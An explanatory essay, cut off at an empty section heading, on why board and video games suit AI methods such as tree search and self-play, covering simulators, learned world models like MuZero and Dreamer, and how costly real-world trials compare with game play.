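# Why games suit AI, and whether science, business and politics share the features that made them tractable

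## The argument that games suit AI, and the terms it uses

Games have served as a test of artificial intelligence (AI) since the 1950s, when Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a checkers program that learned in part by playing against itself. Programs have since beaten the best human players of chess, Go, poker and several video games. Many researchers doubt that these victories show much about what machines can do elsewhere, because a game has exact rules, a known set of moves and an undisputed winner, and a computer can easily play it millions of times. These features help a machine learn, and science, business and politics seem to offer far less help of this kind. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018), Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, summarized the argument by calling games "a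 very, very unusual thing."

### What a game is to a learning system

Noughts and crosses is simple enough to illustrate each term. The *environment* is whatever an agent acts on and gets observations and rewards from. Here it is the three-by-three grid, the rules and the opponent. A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment, which in this game consists of what each square contains and whose turn it is. The *action space* is the set of moves available to the player in a given state. Suppose crosses hold the top-left corner and the centre, noughts hold the other two squares of the top row, and crosses are to move. Five squares are empty, so the action space contains five moves. One of them, the bottom-right corner, completes a diagonal and wins.

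The rules determine which state follows from any state and action, and also when the game ends and who has won. A *reward* is the number the agent is trained to maximise, here +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action given what the agent observes. "Take the centre if it is free, otherwise any corner" is a policy, though a weak one. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, a large adjustable formula that gives each available move a probability.

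For a game this small a computer needs no learning at all. It can calculate the value v(s) of every state by working backwards from finished games. If the opponent has just completed a line, the player to move has lost and v(s) = −1. If the grid is full and nobody has a line, v(s) = 0. In every other state

v(s) = the largest value of −v(s′) over all available actions,

where s′ is the state that follows the action. The minus sign is there because noughts and crosses is a *zero-sum game*, one in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. There are at most 9 × 8 × 7 × … × 1 = 362,880 orders in which to fill the grid, so the calculation is over in a moment, and the empty grid comes out at 0: two perfect players draw.

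The same formula defines perfect play in chess and Go, but it is of no practical use there. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves and a game lasts about 80 moves, which gives roughly 35⁸⁰, or 10¹²³, lines of play. Go has about 250 moves per position and 150 moves per game, which gives about 10³⁶⁰. Programs for these games can examine only a tiny sample of the possibilities.

*Reinforcement learning* is learning a policy by trial and error from rewards. In its simplest form, the program begins with random moves. After a win, it becomes slightly more likely to repeat the moves it chose, and after a loss, slightly less likely. One game provides little information, since the winner may have played two good moves and a blunder, but over thousands of games the blunder appears in more losses than wins, so its probability falls. In *Reinforcement learning's foundational flaw* (The Gradient,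 2018), Andrey Kurenkov, then a graduate student at Stanford, compares this to learning an unfamiliar board game from a friend who lists the valid moves but never explains the scoring.

*Search* means trying moves in a simulator before choosing one. A *simulator* is a program that returns the next state for any state and action and can go back to any earlier point. For a board game, the rules written as code are the simulator. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, used two networks to make search practical. One estimated which player was ahead, so the program needed to look only a few moves ahead, and the other proposed plausible moves, so it could ignore most of the rest. Exact simulators are rare outside games, so researchers often use a *world model*, a simulator that is learned from data and therefore approximate. Caches to Caches' *DeepMind's AlphaZero and The Real World* (2018) gives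 the example of a robot that tries to predict what its camera will see next. Video predictors at the time became inaccurate after a few frames, but a robot might need to predict hundreds to plan ahead.

In *self-play*, a program trains against current or past copies of itself. This gives it an opponent of its own strength at every stage and as many games as its computers can run. AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that studied no human games, started with random moves and went on to beat the older program 100 games to none. Search also improves the learning. Dwarkesh Patel points out on the Dwarkesh Podcast that AlphaGo's search suggests a better action at every move, so training can correct the network move by move without having to determine from the final result which moves mattered.

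### The victories

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which drew on centuries of human chess knowledge, beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, and in 2011 IBM's Watson won the television quiz Jeopardy!. DeepMind's first prominent result, in 2013, was a program that learned seven Atari video games, three of them at expert level. In 2016 AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in history, by four games to one. In January 2017 Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon University, finished $1.7 million ahead of four professionals after twenty days of two-player poker. That August a bot from OpenAI beat leading players of the video game Dota 2 one-on-one, and OpenAI's later bots beat a human team at five against five. AlphaZero, which DeepMind first described in December 2017, mastered chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi with one algorithm. Early in 2018 Quanta Magazine still counted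 the war game StarCraft II as out of reach, but a DeepMind agent reached its Grandmaster level in 2019. The latest addition is Stratego, a board game in which players conceal the ranks of their pieces. According to CHIP's *Padł ostatni bastion. AI pokonało ludzkość w grze Stratego* (2026), a program called Ataraxos won fifteen games, drew four and lost one against Pim Niemeijer, four times world champion, after 163 million training games that cost about $8,000. Humans have not caught up in the older games. Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked Go player, beat the program KataGo 2–1 in July 2026, but with a two-stone head start, and International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* (2026) quotes him as saying that an even game is currently impossible to win.

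### What makes Go convenient

Researchers began to list the features that make Go convenient for AI soon after AlphaGo's success. Andrej Karpathy, then at OpenAI, published such a list in 2017, in *AlphaGo, in context*, and Kurenkov followed a year later with nine properties. He describes Go as deterministic (the same move in the same state always has the same result), discrete (the moves are separate and countable), static (the board does not change while a player thinks), fully observable, fully known, single-agent, episodic (play comes in separate games), possible to simulate with little computation, and easy to score. Go has two players, so "single-agent" presumably means that the opponent counts as part of the environment. The only difficulty Kurenkov grants is the branching factor, the number of moves available at each turn. He concludes that Go is still an easy problem, though it may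 be "the hardest easy problem".

The researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed in the same year gave a shorter list. They began with *perfect information*, which means every player sees the whole state and all earlier moves. Its opposite is *hidden information*, where some players know things that others do not, such as their own cards. They also mentioned a goal that can be expressed as a single number, self-play that provides a well-matched opponent, and a world that a computer can simulate perfectly.

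Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, shared a Nobel Prize for predicting the shapes of proteins. In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (2024), he gave three conditions that make a problem outside games suited to the same methods: a massive space of combinations to search, a clear objective to optimise, and either plenty of data or an accurate and efficient simulator, preferably both.

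| Feature | Kurenkov | Quanta Magazine's interviewees | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear score or objective | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accurate, cheap simulator | Yes | Yes | Yes, but ample data can replace it |
| Perfect information | Yes | Yes | Not required |
| Determinism, discrete moves, a board that waits | Yes | Not mentioned | Not required |
| Opponent of equal strength | Not mentioned | Yes, through self-play | Not required |
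| Enormous number of possibilities | The one thing that makes Go hard | An obstacle | A condition of suitability |

All of them want a clear score and value a simulator. They disagree less than it appears about the number of possibilities. Kurenkov is explaining why Go is easier than it seems, whereas Hassabis is choosing problems large enough to justify using learning, which excludes any the size of noughts and crosses.

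A problem can meet Hassabis's conditions even if it involves chance, hidden facts and continuous movement, so far more of the world qualifies on his list than on Kurenkov's. AI's victories in games support the shorter list, which is Hassabis's. By Kurenkov's own count, Dota 2 lacks five of his nine properties: it is not discrete, static, fully observable, single-agent or episodic. (The last is debatable, since people play Dota in separate matches too.) Poker involves hidden cards and the luck of the deal, and Stratego hides half the pieces on the board. Machines won at all of these games, and every one had a simulator and an undisputed way to decide who had won. Kurenkov also notes that OpenAI's bots received the state of Dota through a software interface, so they didn't have to see the screen or move a hand. That kind of interface belongs on the list too.

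### Open-ended domains and ill-structured problems

An *open-ended domain* is an area of activity where nobody has fixed the possible moves, the rules or the goals in advance. The distinction between such domains and games is much older than AlphaGo. In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973), Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, set out six characteristics of a well-structured problem. There is a definite test for any proposed solution, and a mechanical way to apply it. The solver can represent the starting state, the goal and every state in between. It can also represent the legal moves, along with any others it might consider. Any knowledge it may acquire about the problem fits into the same representation. If the problem involves acting on the outside world, the representation reflects the laws of nature with complete accuracy. All of this takes only a feasible amount of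 computation.

Simon's main example of an ill-structured problem is designing a house. The architect starts with no definite test for a finished design. Nobody could list every form and material that might come up, and Simon's own list includes ice and camel's hides. Drawings and models do not predict whether the roof will leak. The psychologist Stephen Reed, who returned to Simon's article after four decades of further research, similarly contrasts puzzles, which have well-defined initial and goal states with legal moves between them, with design problems, whose initial, intermediate and goal states are incompletely specified.

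Simon denied that chess passes all six tests. Every chess position has a best move in principle, but a program has to choose the move that scores highest on some approximate evaluation, and that move can still lose the game. The difficulty grows over a whole game, because moves can't be taken back and the opponent's replies differ from the ones the program expected, so the player has to keep redefining the problem. Chess is therefore well structured "in the small", during the choice of a single move, and ill structured "in the large", over a whole game. On this view, structure depends partly on the power of the solver. The rules of chess haven't changed since 1973, when Simon could point to the modest ability of the best programs, but programs now evaluate positions so accurately that their remaining errors give a human champion little to exploit.

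Simon made the opposite point about design. An architect divides the house into parts, such as a floor plan, a structure and a heating system, until each is for a while a well-structured problem. Simon quoted an account of how the British Admiralty designed a battleship, in which some fourteen departments, each with a fairly definite task, settled the final details. He concluded that no real boundary separates well-structured problems from ill-structured ones, and that AI needs no new kind of process to deal with the ill-structured ones. Yet he conceded that much of the effort in problem solving goes into giving a problem its structure, and only a fraction into solving it afterwards. The inventors of chess and Go did that structuring long ago, but somebody still has to do it for a house or a government's policy.

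### Three separate claims

The case for treating games as exceptional combines three claims, which people often run together:

1. The convenient features of games explain the victories.
2. Open-ended domains lack those features.
3. The victories are therefore weak evidence of general ability.

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, offered a different explanation for the victories, telling Quanta Magazine that the winning methods were decades old and had simply received more computation. Kurenkov explains OpenAI's success at Dota the same way. This explanation is partly compatible with the argument that games suit AI, because more processors help a learning program only if it has something to run on them, and a simulator lets it turn processor time into experience of the game. The convenient features of games could still explain less than the argument suggests,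 since programs also won at Dota, poker and Stratego, which lack several of them.

One can accept that the features explain the victories but deny that open-ended domains lack them. Hassabis takes roughly this position, holding that many scientific problems meet his three conditions. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he likens the score of a game to the free energy of a natural system, which a program can try to minimise. People can also turn a skill into a game, as programming contests do by setting definite problems and scoring the answers. *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (The Decoder, 2026) describes a system that solved all five problems in one such final and scored 8,300 points to the best human's 4,300.

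Modern Descartes' *From GnuGo to AlphaGo Zero* (2025) makes a similar denial for a different reason. It argues that Go is hard in many of the same ways as robotics or theorem proving, which also combine a vaguely specified problem with a huge space of solutions. The rules of Go are plainly not vague, but a player does find it hard to judge an unfinished position, and on this point the argument agrees with Simon on chess. The main reservation comes from Hassabis himself, who tells Manyika that asking the right question is the hardest part of science and that he does not think AI systems can yet do it as well as human experts. His optimism is therefore best founded for problems that somebody has already posed.

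Someone may accept that politics has neither a simulator nor an agreed score and still deny that the victories are weak evidence, usually because of the method behind them. Patel, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, calls AlphaGo "the cleanest worked example of the primitives of intelligence", by which he means search, learning from experience and self-play. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) credits the principles of reinforcement learning with a pivotal part in improving the reasoning of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. A Go program must also *generalize*, or perform well in situations it did not meet in training, because it can see only a tiny fraction of the possible positions. But a method that works on many problems does not necessarily produce a system that can handle many, and Kurenkov objects that every version of AlphaGo was an expensive machine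 that could only play an abstract board game.

The conclusion could be true even if both claims before it were false. François Chollet, a researcher then at Google, warned in Quanta Magazine against overestimating victories at games, arguing that humans are not very good at them. If he is right, beating a champion is a low bar whatever the features of the game, and his objection would stand even if every business and parliament could be simulated exactly.

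## Known rules, listed moves and exact simulators

The exact simulator is the easiest to illustrate of the features researchers list. In the noughts-and-crosses position described above, a program that has the rules can list the five legal moves, place a cross in one square and check for a completed line. If there is none, it can list noughts' four replies and follow each one further. It can then remove the cross and try the next square from exactly the same starting position, or save any later position and return to it.

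With an exact simulator, a program can repeatedly undo a move, try another from the same position with nothing else changed, and compare the results. A company that raises its prices sees how customers react, but it can't go back to the day of the decision and leave prices alone to see what would have happened.

### One round of tree search

Early chess programs tried every move. Aske Plaat explains in *Learning to Play* that a harmless-looking move may hide a deep attack, which a program is sure to find only if it skips nothing. Monte Carlo tree search, which dates from 2006, samples moves instead of trying them all, and it worked much better in Go.

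*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the search AlphaZero uses. The program builds a tree whose root is the current position and whose branches are moves. For each move it stores three numbers: P, the probability the neural network assigned to the move before the search tried it; N, the number of times the search has tried it; and Q, the average value of the positions it has led to, scaled here from 0 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). Each round of search has three stages.

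The first is selection. The program follows the move with the highest score, where

score = Q + 1.25 × P × √(total visits to the position) / (1 + N).

This is the formula that Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, give for AlphaZero's successor, without a term that hardly matters until the visits run into the thousands. Suppose a position has three plausible moves and the search has visited it 100 times:

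| Move | P | N | Q | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 70 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| B | 0.3 | 25 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| C | 0.1 | 5 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

Move C has the lowest average, but the program has tried it only five times, so the program tries it next. It then chooses the opponent's reply in the same way, from the opponent's point of view, and continues down the tree until it makes a move it has not yet tried.

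The second stage is expansion. The program applies the rules to produce the new position, and the network evaluates it once, estimating its value and giving a probability to each available move. If the game is over, the rules determine the result, so the program needs no estimate.

The third stage is backup, in which the program includes the new value in the average of every move that led to the new position. If that position is worth 0.12 to the player choosing between A, B and C, the average for C falls to (5 × 0.48 + 0.12) / 6 = 0.42. C's score drops to 0.60, and the program goes back to A in the next round. If the position is worth 0.66 instead, the average for C rises to 0.51 and the program looks at C again.

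AlphaZero ran 800 such rounds for every move of its training games, which took about 40 milliseconds in chess. It chose each move according to how often the search had visited the available options. The network then learned to predict the visit counts and the result of the game, so its output before any search came to resemble the result of one. In matches, AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish, the leading conventional program, examined 70 million, yet AlphaZero lost none of their 100 games.

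Averaging can also reduce the effect of evaluation errors. A conventional search passes the best value it finds up the tree, along with any error the evaluation function made in it. Silver and colleagues argue that errors in both directions tend to cancel in an average over many positions. This helps only with errors in evaluating positions. AlphaZero made no errors about which position a move would lead to, because it used the exact rules to generate every position in the tree.

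### Lists of moves

Tree search also needs to know which moves exist. In the large games the list can be long:

| Game | Choices at each step | What they consist of |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 362 | 361 points on the board, or a pass |
| Chess | 4,672 | 64 starting squares × 73 kinds of movement |
| Shogi | 11,259 | 81 squares × 139 kinds of movement or drop |
| Dota 2 | 8,000 to 80,000 | Depends on the character the program controls |
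| StarCraft II | About 10²⁶ | A type of action, the units to perform it, a target, and when to act next |

Most entries in the chess list are illegal at any given moment, and AlphaZero uses the rules to set their probability to zero.

Engineers partly designed the list of moves for Dota 2. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report that they divided continuous choices into separate options, supported only 17 of the game's 117 characters and left out items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written scripts set the order in which characters bought items. Even then, a game lasted about 20,000 steps, far more than in chess or Go. OpenAI's program drew each action from the probabilities its network produced, without searching a tree.

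No program could go through 10²⁶ possible actions one by one. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues had their agent, AlphaStar, assemble each action from parts, with each choice depending on those before it. This made choosing an action manageable, but it did not ensure that the agent would discover good strategies. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units does worse at first if it builds aircraft and uses them clumsily, and it is very unlikely to find the thousands of steps needed to use them well by acting at random. The researchers therefore began by training the agent on recordings of human games and penalized it for straying too far from human habits.

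In an open-ended domain, a good move may be one that nobody has listed, such as a new kind of contract or experiment. AlphaStar suggests that this is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because nobody had individually listed its 10²⁶ actions either. A vocabulary of 50,000 words likewise gives about 10⁹⁴ different twenty-word strings, and most proposals that a firm or a parliament might consider can be put into words. But no rule excludes the useless strings the way the rules of chess exclude illegal moves, and no simulator shows what would follow from adopting the others. Some good moves also introduce a new part, such as an instrument that measures something for the first time, and recombining the existing parts would not produce it.

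People cope with long lists of possible actions by thinking in larger units. Caches to Caches describes a robot that has to reach a point in an unfamiliar building. Planning every footstep would be hopeless, so the program treats each boundary between explored and unexplored space as one possible action, "go there and look beyond". A learned model estimates how likely each boundary is to lead to the goal, and a tree search compares the options. In simulation, the robot learned to avoid most offices, which are usually dead ends, and arrived much sooner. But its designers chose those actions for this one task, and they would be useless for a task such as washing dishes.

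### What is lost when the model is learned

In 2018 two researchers told Quanta Magazine why they thought needing a simulator would limit these methods. Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student at Berkeley working with robot arms, said that all the results had come from settings "where you can perfectly simulate the world". Simulators of robot arms include the basic physics but not the details of touching a surface, so a robot needs real experience to learn to screw on a bottle cap. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wrote that there is "a huge difference" between a perfect model and a learned one, especially when reality is complex.

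A result called the *simulation lemma* limits how large Bengio's difference can be. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) attributes the first proof to Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. Suppose that for every state and action, the model's probability for any event at the next step is wrong by at most ε. Rewards lie between 0 and R, and each step of delay multiplies the weight of a reward by γ, a number slightly below 1. The *effective horizon*, H = 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of steps that matter. Then for any policy

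|true value − value predicted by the model| ≤ γ ε R H².

The error bound grows with the square of H because a wrong prediction at any of about H steps can put the program in the wrong state and so affect all the rewards after it. Those rewards total at most R × H, so each step can add up to ε × R × H to the error in a policy's predicted value, and all the steps together can add about ε × R × H². If the rewards are learned too, an error of at most ε_r in each adds only ε_r × H. A planner that picks the policy with the highest predicted value can end up with one that is worse than the best by up to twice the total error, because it may overestimate the policy it picks and underestimate the best one.

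With γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps, and with R = 1 no policy can be worth more than 100. If ε is 1%, the lemma's bound on the error is 99, which is almost no guarantee. If ε is 0.01%, the bound is less than 1. With an exact simulator, ε is zero and so is the error, however far the program looks ahead.

This worst-case bound is slightly pessimistic. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) proves a tighter one, which grows more slowly than ε. A prediction that has already left the true path can't leave it again, and counting only the first departure reduces the 99 in the example to about 50. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that further improvement has to come from training models differently, because sharper analysis can add little.

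The chance that a model stays on the true path falls quickly as the plan gets longer. If errors are independent, a model that is right on 99% of steps has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting every step of a 100-step plan right, and about a 5% chance for a 300-step plan. Even a model that is right on 99.99% of steps would get through the 20,000 steps of a Dota game without an error only 14% of the time.

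Real errors are seldom independent, and how much they matter depends on the environment. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives a bound that takes this into account. If the model is off by a distance of at most Δ at each step, then after n steps it is off by at most

Δ × (1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹),

where K is the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two states. Take Δ = 0.01 and 100 steps. With K = 0.9 the total stays below 0.1, with K = 1 it reaches 1, and with K = 1.1 it can reach almost 1,400. A marble settling in a bowl is a case of the first kind, because wherever it starts it ends at the bottom. The balls in a billiards break are a case of the last.

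Where a model is wrong also matters. *PAC Reinforcement Learning with an Imperfect Model* (2020) shows that, in the worst case, a model that is wrong about only one action in one state can be useless if nobody knows which one. Success might depend on that action, and finding it can take as many real trials as there are states. The paper also gives natural conditions that rule out such cases.

### MuZero

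DeepMind's 2019 program MuZero searches a tree of possible moves without being given the rules. It uses three neural networks. The first turns the program's input, such as a Go board or an Atari screen, into a hidden state, which is a set of numbers. The second takes a hidden state and a possible move and predicts the next hidden state and the immediate reward. The third uses a hidden state to estimate which moves are promising and how valuable the situation is.

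The hidden state doesn't have to resemble the board. During training, the program ran its model five moves ahead and adjusted the networks until their predictions of moves, values and rewards matched the results of its searches and what had happened in play, so the model can ignore anything that doesn't affect the game. David Silver, who led the work, described this to Fortune in 2020 as being able to "make up your own internal fiction about how the world works", as long as the fiction agreed with reality when the program used it.

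AlphaZero's search used the rules to produce the next position, exclude illegal moves and recognize the end of a game. MuZero replaced all three uses with learned predictions. It still received the list of legal moves for the current position in the real game, and it learned from real games, in which the real rules determined every position and the result. MuZero therefore planned without a simulator but still trained with one, and its main Atari results took 20 billion frames of play. It also treated every move as having one definite result, and it did not address games with hidden information, such as poker.

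Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero equalled AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. It also set a new record across 57 Atari games, beating the previous best program in 42 of them. In Go, MuZero continued to improve with longer searches, up to ten seconds per move, a hundred times what it had in training, and matched the performance of a search using AlphaZero's perfect model. In Atari, longer searches helped only slightly, and the gain stopped at around 100 rounds of search. The researchers suggest this may be because the model was less accurate.

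In *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024), Guei, Ju and colleagues tested that explanation by training small versions of MuZero with an extra network that translated hidden states back into pictures. In small-board Go and in Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game, the imagined boards stayed accurate for a few moves but were blurred after twenty. In the Atari games, small moving objects such as balls and ghosts became inaccurate sooner. All the models did worse in unfamiliar situations. The Gomoku search included illegal moves, such as placing a stone on an occupied point, and continued after one side had won, though its estimate of the winner remained accurate for about ten moves past the end.

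The program played well despite this because the errors in its value estimates went in both directions and largely cancelled out when averaged, or at least stayed within limits. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance fell once the search ran to thousands of rounds, whereas in the board games it kept rising with more search. Bengio was therefore right to qualify his objection. Using a learned model instead of a perfect one made no practical difference to play in Go, but in visually complicated games it limited how far ahead the program could usefully look.

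The first practical use Silver proposed was video compression. He told Fortune that early experiments suggested a possible 5% saving in bandwidth. This is a real problem, but an unusually convenient one for AI, because an agent can run the compression software as often as needed and measure the result exactly.

### Dreamer and Genie

The Dreamer programs also learn a model, but they use it to generate experience for training a policy rather than to search at every move. Danijar Hafner and colleagues first described DreamerV3 in 2023 and published it in Nature in 2025. It handled more than 150 tasks with the same settings, and in the building game Minecraft it was the first program to obtain diamonds without human examples. Getting diamonds takes a long chain of steps, from cutting wood to making an iron pickaxe. DreamerV3 simulated only about fifteen steps at a time and estimated the value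 of what followed, which limits how far the model's errors can accumulate.

DreamerV3 still practised in the real game. Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap presented in September 2025, learned its model from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play and trained its policy entirely within that model before the researchers tested it in Minecraft. It reached a diamond, which requires more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, in fewer than 1% of hour-long attempts, but made simpler tools far more reliably. Its model keeps only about ten seconds of play in memory and sometimes gets the player's inventory wrong.

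This result goes further than MuZero's towards answering Finn's first objection, because the program needed no simulator of Minecraft during training. But it needed a great many recordings of people playing. Few businesses or governments have comparable records that pair every action with what the person saw at the time.

Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, generates an environment from a written description. A user can move through it at 24 frames a second, and it stays largely consistent for a few minutes. This is a large advance on the video predictors of 2018, which failed after a few frames. DeepMind said that agents have only a narrow range of actions, that the model has difficulty with several independent agents in one scene, and that it can't reproduce real places accurately. A prototype that Google opened to some subscribers in January 2026 limited each visit to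 60 seconds.

Planning depends on how a scene behaves, and a scene can look right but behave incorrectly. Genie 3 also supplies no score, so somebody has to define success separately for the worlds it generates. Finn's point about touch is the least affected by this work, because Dreamer 4 and Genie 3 predict images, and whether a bottle cap catches on its thread depends on forces a camera does not record. Researchers who train robots in simulation usually start from hand-written physics instead, then have to deal with the remaining errors on the real robot.

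## Cheap trials in games and costly trials in the world

An exact simulator lets a program take back moves and play an enormous number of games. Someone who played ten games of chess a day for sixty years would play about 220,000. AlphaZero played 44 million in nine hours of training, passing 220,000 in under three minutes.

| Program | Play during training | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, first version | 4.9 million games | About 3 days |
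| AlphaGo Zero, larger version | 29 million games | About 40 days |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million games | 9 hours |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million games | 12 hours |
| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million games | 34 hours |
| OpenAI Five (Dota 2) | About 45,000 years | 180 days, spread over 10 months |
| AlphaStar (StarCraft II) | Roughly 1,000 years for each of 12 agents | 44 days |

The AlphaGo Zero figures come from *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues), and the AlphaZero figures come from Silver and colleagues. OpenAI (2019) gives the total for OpenAI Five, which beat the Dota 2 world champions in April 2019. The AlphaStar total is an estimate based on rates from Vinyals and colleagues, who report that each agent learned from about 50,000 steps a second, used each step twice, and acted about once every 370 milliseconds of game time.

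These totals depend on the method as well as the game. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help*, the AlphaGo that preceded AlphaGo Zero played 30 million training games over several months, six times as many as its much stronger successor. The total for OpenAI Five is also higher than necessary, because the program and the game kept changing during training. When Berner and colleagues trained a second agent on the final version alone, it beat the first in over 98% of games with about a fifth of the computing power, though a fifth of 45,000 years is still 9,000 years.

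### Four meanings of "cheap"

People who call trials in games cheap may mean that each one costs little, finishes quickly, can run alongside many others, or does no lasting harm if it goes badly. Few activities outside games have all four advantages, and some games lack one.

Training games cost very little. The Stratego program Ataraxos played about 20,000 of them per dollar. Eric Jang, a former Google robotics researcher, says on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a few thousand dollars of rented computing can now produce a strong Go program, which once took a DeepMind team and millions of dollars. Part of the saving comes from KataGo, whose developer cut the computing needed by a factor of 40.

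Individual games can run slowly and still supply many trials if enough of them run at once. In training, AlphaZero finished an 80-move chess game in about three seconds, but Berner and colleagues ran their Dota games at half the speed of human play because their machines could then run slightly more than twice as many at once. At that speed, they needed about 180,000 games running at once to get through 250 years of play a day.

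Running more games at once has diminishing returns. In Berner and colleagues' experiments, learning from eight times as much play in each update made early training only about 2.5 times faster. A larger batch shows more reliably how to change the policy, but the program still has to make many changes one after another.

The last advantage of games is that mistakes do no lasting harm, which matters because learning by trial and error involves many of them. In each of AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games against itself, one copy lost, but the next game still began from an empty board.

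| Kind of trial | Low price | Quick result | Many at once | No lasting harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go in self-play | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dota 2 in self-play | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Clinical trial | No | Seldom | Yes, across many hospitals | No |
| Road test | No | A trip is short, but crashes are rare | Yes, with a fleet | No |
| Product launch | No | No | Seldom, since launches share a market | No |

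A clinical trial can enrol thousands of patients at once, but the risk of harm makes researchers start with a few dozen people and wait for the results before they enrol hundreds. The risk therefore also removes much of the benefit of testing many patients at the same time.

Testing more driverless cars at once saves time but doesn't reduce the number of risky miles they must drive. American traffic causes roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. To show with 95% confidence that its driverless cars do no worse, a company would need about 250 million miles without a death. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take more than eleven years to drive that far, and two thousand would take seven months.

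A product launch usually lacks all four advantages. Customers remember a bad launch, so a second attempt doesn't start from the same position. The result may also take months to become clear. Some business trials are much closer to games. A large online shop can show two versions of a page to tens of thousands of visitors in a day and withdraw the worse one that evening.

### Telling 51% from 50%

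Suppose one method succeeds half the time and a new one succeeds 51% of the time. The number of trials of each method that it takes to detect the difference is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the methods are equally good, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing the difference when it is real. With rates of 0.50 and 0.51, n is about 39,000 for each method, or 78,000 in all.

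At the rate it played in training, AlphaZero would finish 78,000 games of chess in just under a minute and the same number of Go games in about eight minutes. Running that many trials at one a day would take 215 years.

The number of trials needed falls rapidly as the difference between the methods grows, because the formula divides by the square of that difference. Detecting an improvement from 50% to 60% takes only about 385 trials of each method, or a little over two years at one trial a day. People running slow trials can therefore still detect large improvements, but they miss small ones, and a strong player's advantage often consists of many small improvements.

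A simulator can also reduce the number of trials needed. It can run both methods from the same starting point with the same random events, so most differences in the results come from the methods. Suppose both methods give the same result in 95% of these pairs, the new method alone succeeds in 3%, and the old one alone succeeds in 2%. The difference is still one percentage point, but about 3,900 pairs are enough.

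Learning programs adjust the whole network a little with each batch of games, rather than testing every possible improvement separately, as this calculation might suggest. Errors in one batch partly cancel those in the next. But a program still needs many results to distinguish a slightly better choice from a lucky one.

### Practising in simulation first

When OpenAI announced its Dota victory, it acknowledged that its methods needed an amount of experience that "can be impractical outside of a game or simulated environment". It added that this limitation might be less serious than it sounded, because it had used the same training system to teach a robot hand to turn a block. OpenAI trained the policy entirely in simulation and then used it to control a real hand.

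A policy trained in one simulator may come to depend on that simulator's mistakes. OpenAI addressed this with *domain randomization*, in which each simulated attempt uses new values for quantities such as friction, the object's size and weight, and the strength of the motors. No set of values is exactly right, but because they keep changing, the policy has to work across the whole range, and the real hand becomes one more variation. The policy also has a memory, which lets it adjust to an object while handling it.

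Randomization makes training much longer. OpenAI estimated that learning to turn the block took about three years of simulated experience without randomization and about a hundred with it. Later in 2019 its researchers taught the hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube. A program widened the randomization ranges whenever the policy was doing well, and training took about 13,000 simulated years. A conventional algorithm worked out which faces to turn, and the policy only had to turn them without dropping the cube. The real hand solved the cube in six of ten attempts from moderately scrambled positions and two of ten from the hardest.

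The method has worked better for movements that depend less on delicate contact. In 2021 researchers at ETH Zurich simulated thousands of four-legged robots at once on a single graphics processor. In under four minutes, they trained a policy to walk on flat ground, and they later used policies trained this way on a real robot. In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology beat three former drone-racing champions on a course in Abu Dhabi, using one camera and a neural network trained in simulation. Much of the physics of flight is easy to write down, unlike the details of touch. An approximate simulator was enough for these results, which partly answers Finn's objection about perfect simulation.

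Randomization requires engineers to know what the simulator might get wrong, and roughly by how much. They can measure the friction of a plastic cube and allow for error. It is much harder to say which facts about a new market are uncertain, or what range of competitors' reactions would include the real one. Queensland Brain Institute's *Google AlphaGo Zero masters the game in three days* similarly cautions that for many practical problems the simulations would take too much computing or the rules are unclear.

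### Learning more from each trial

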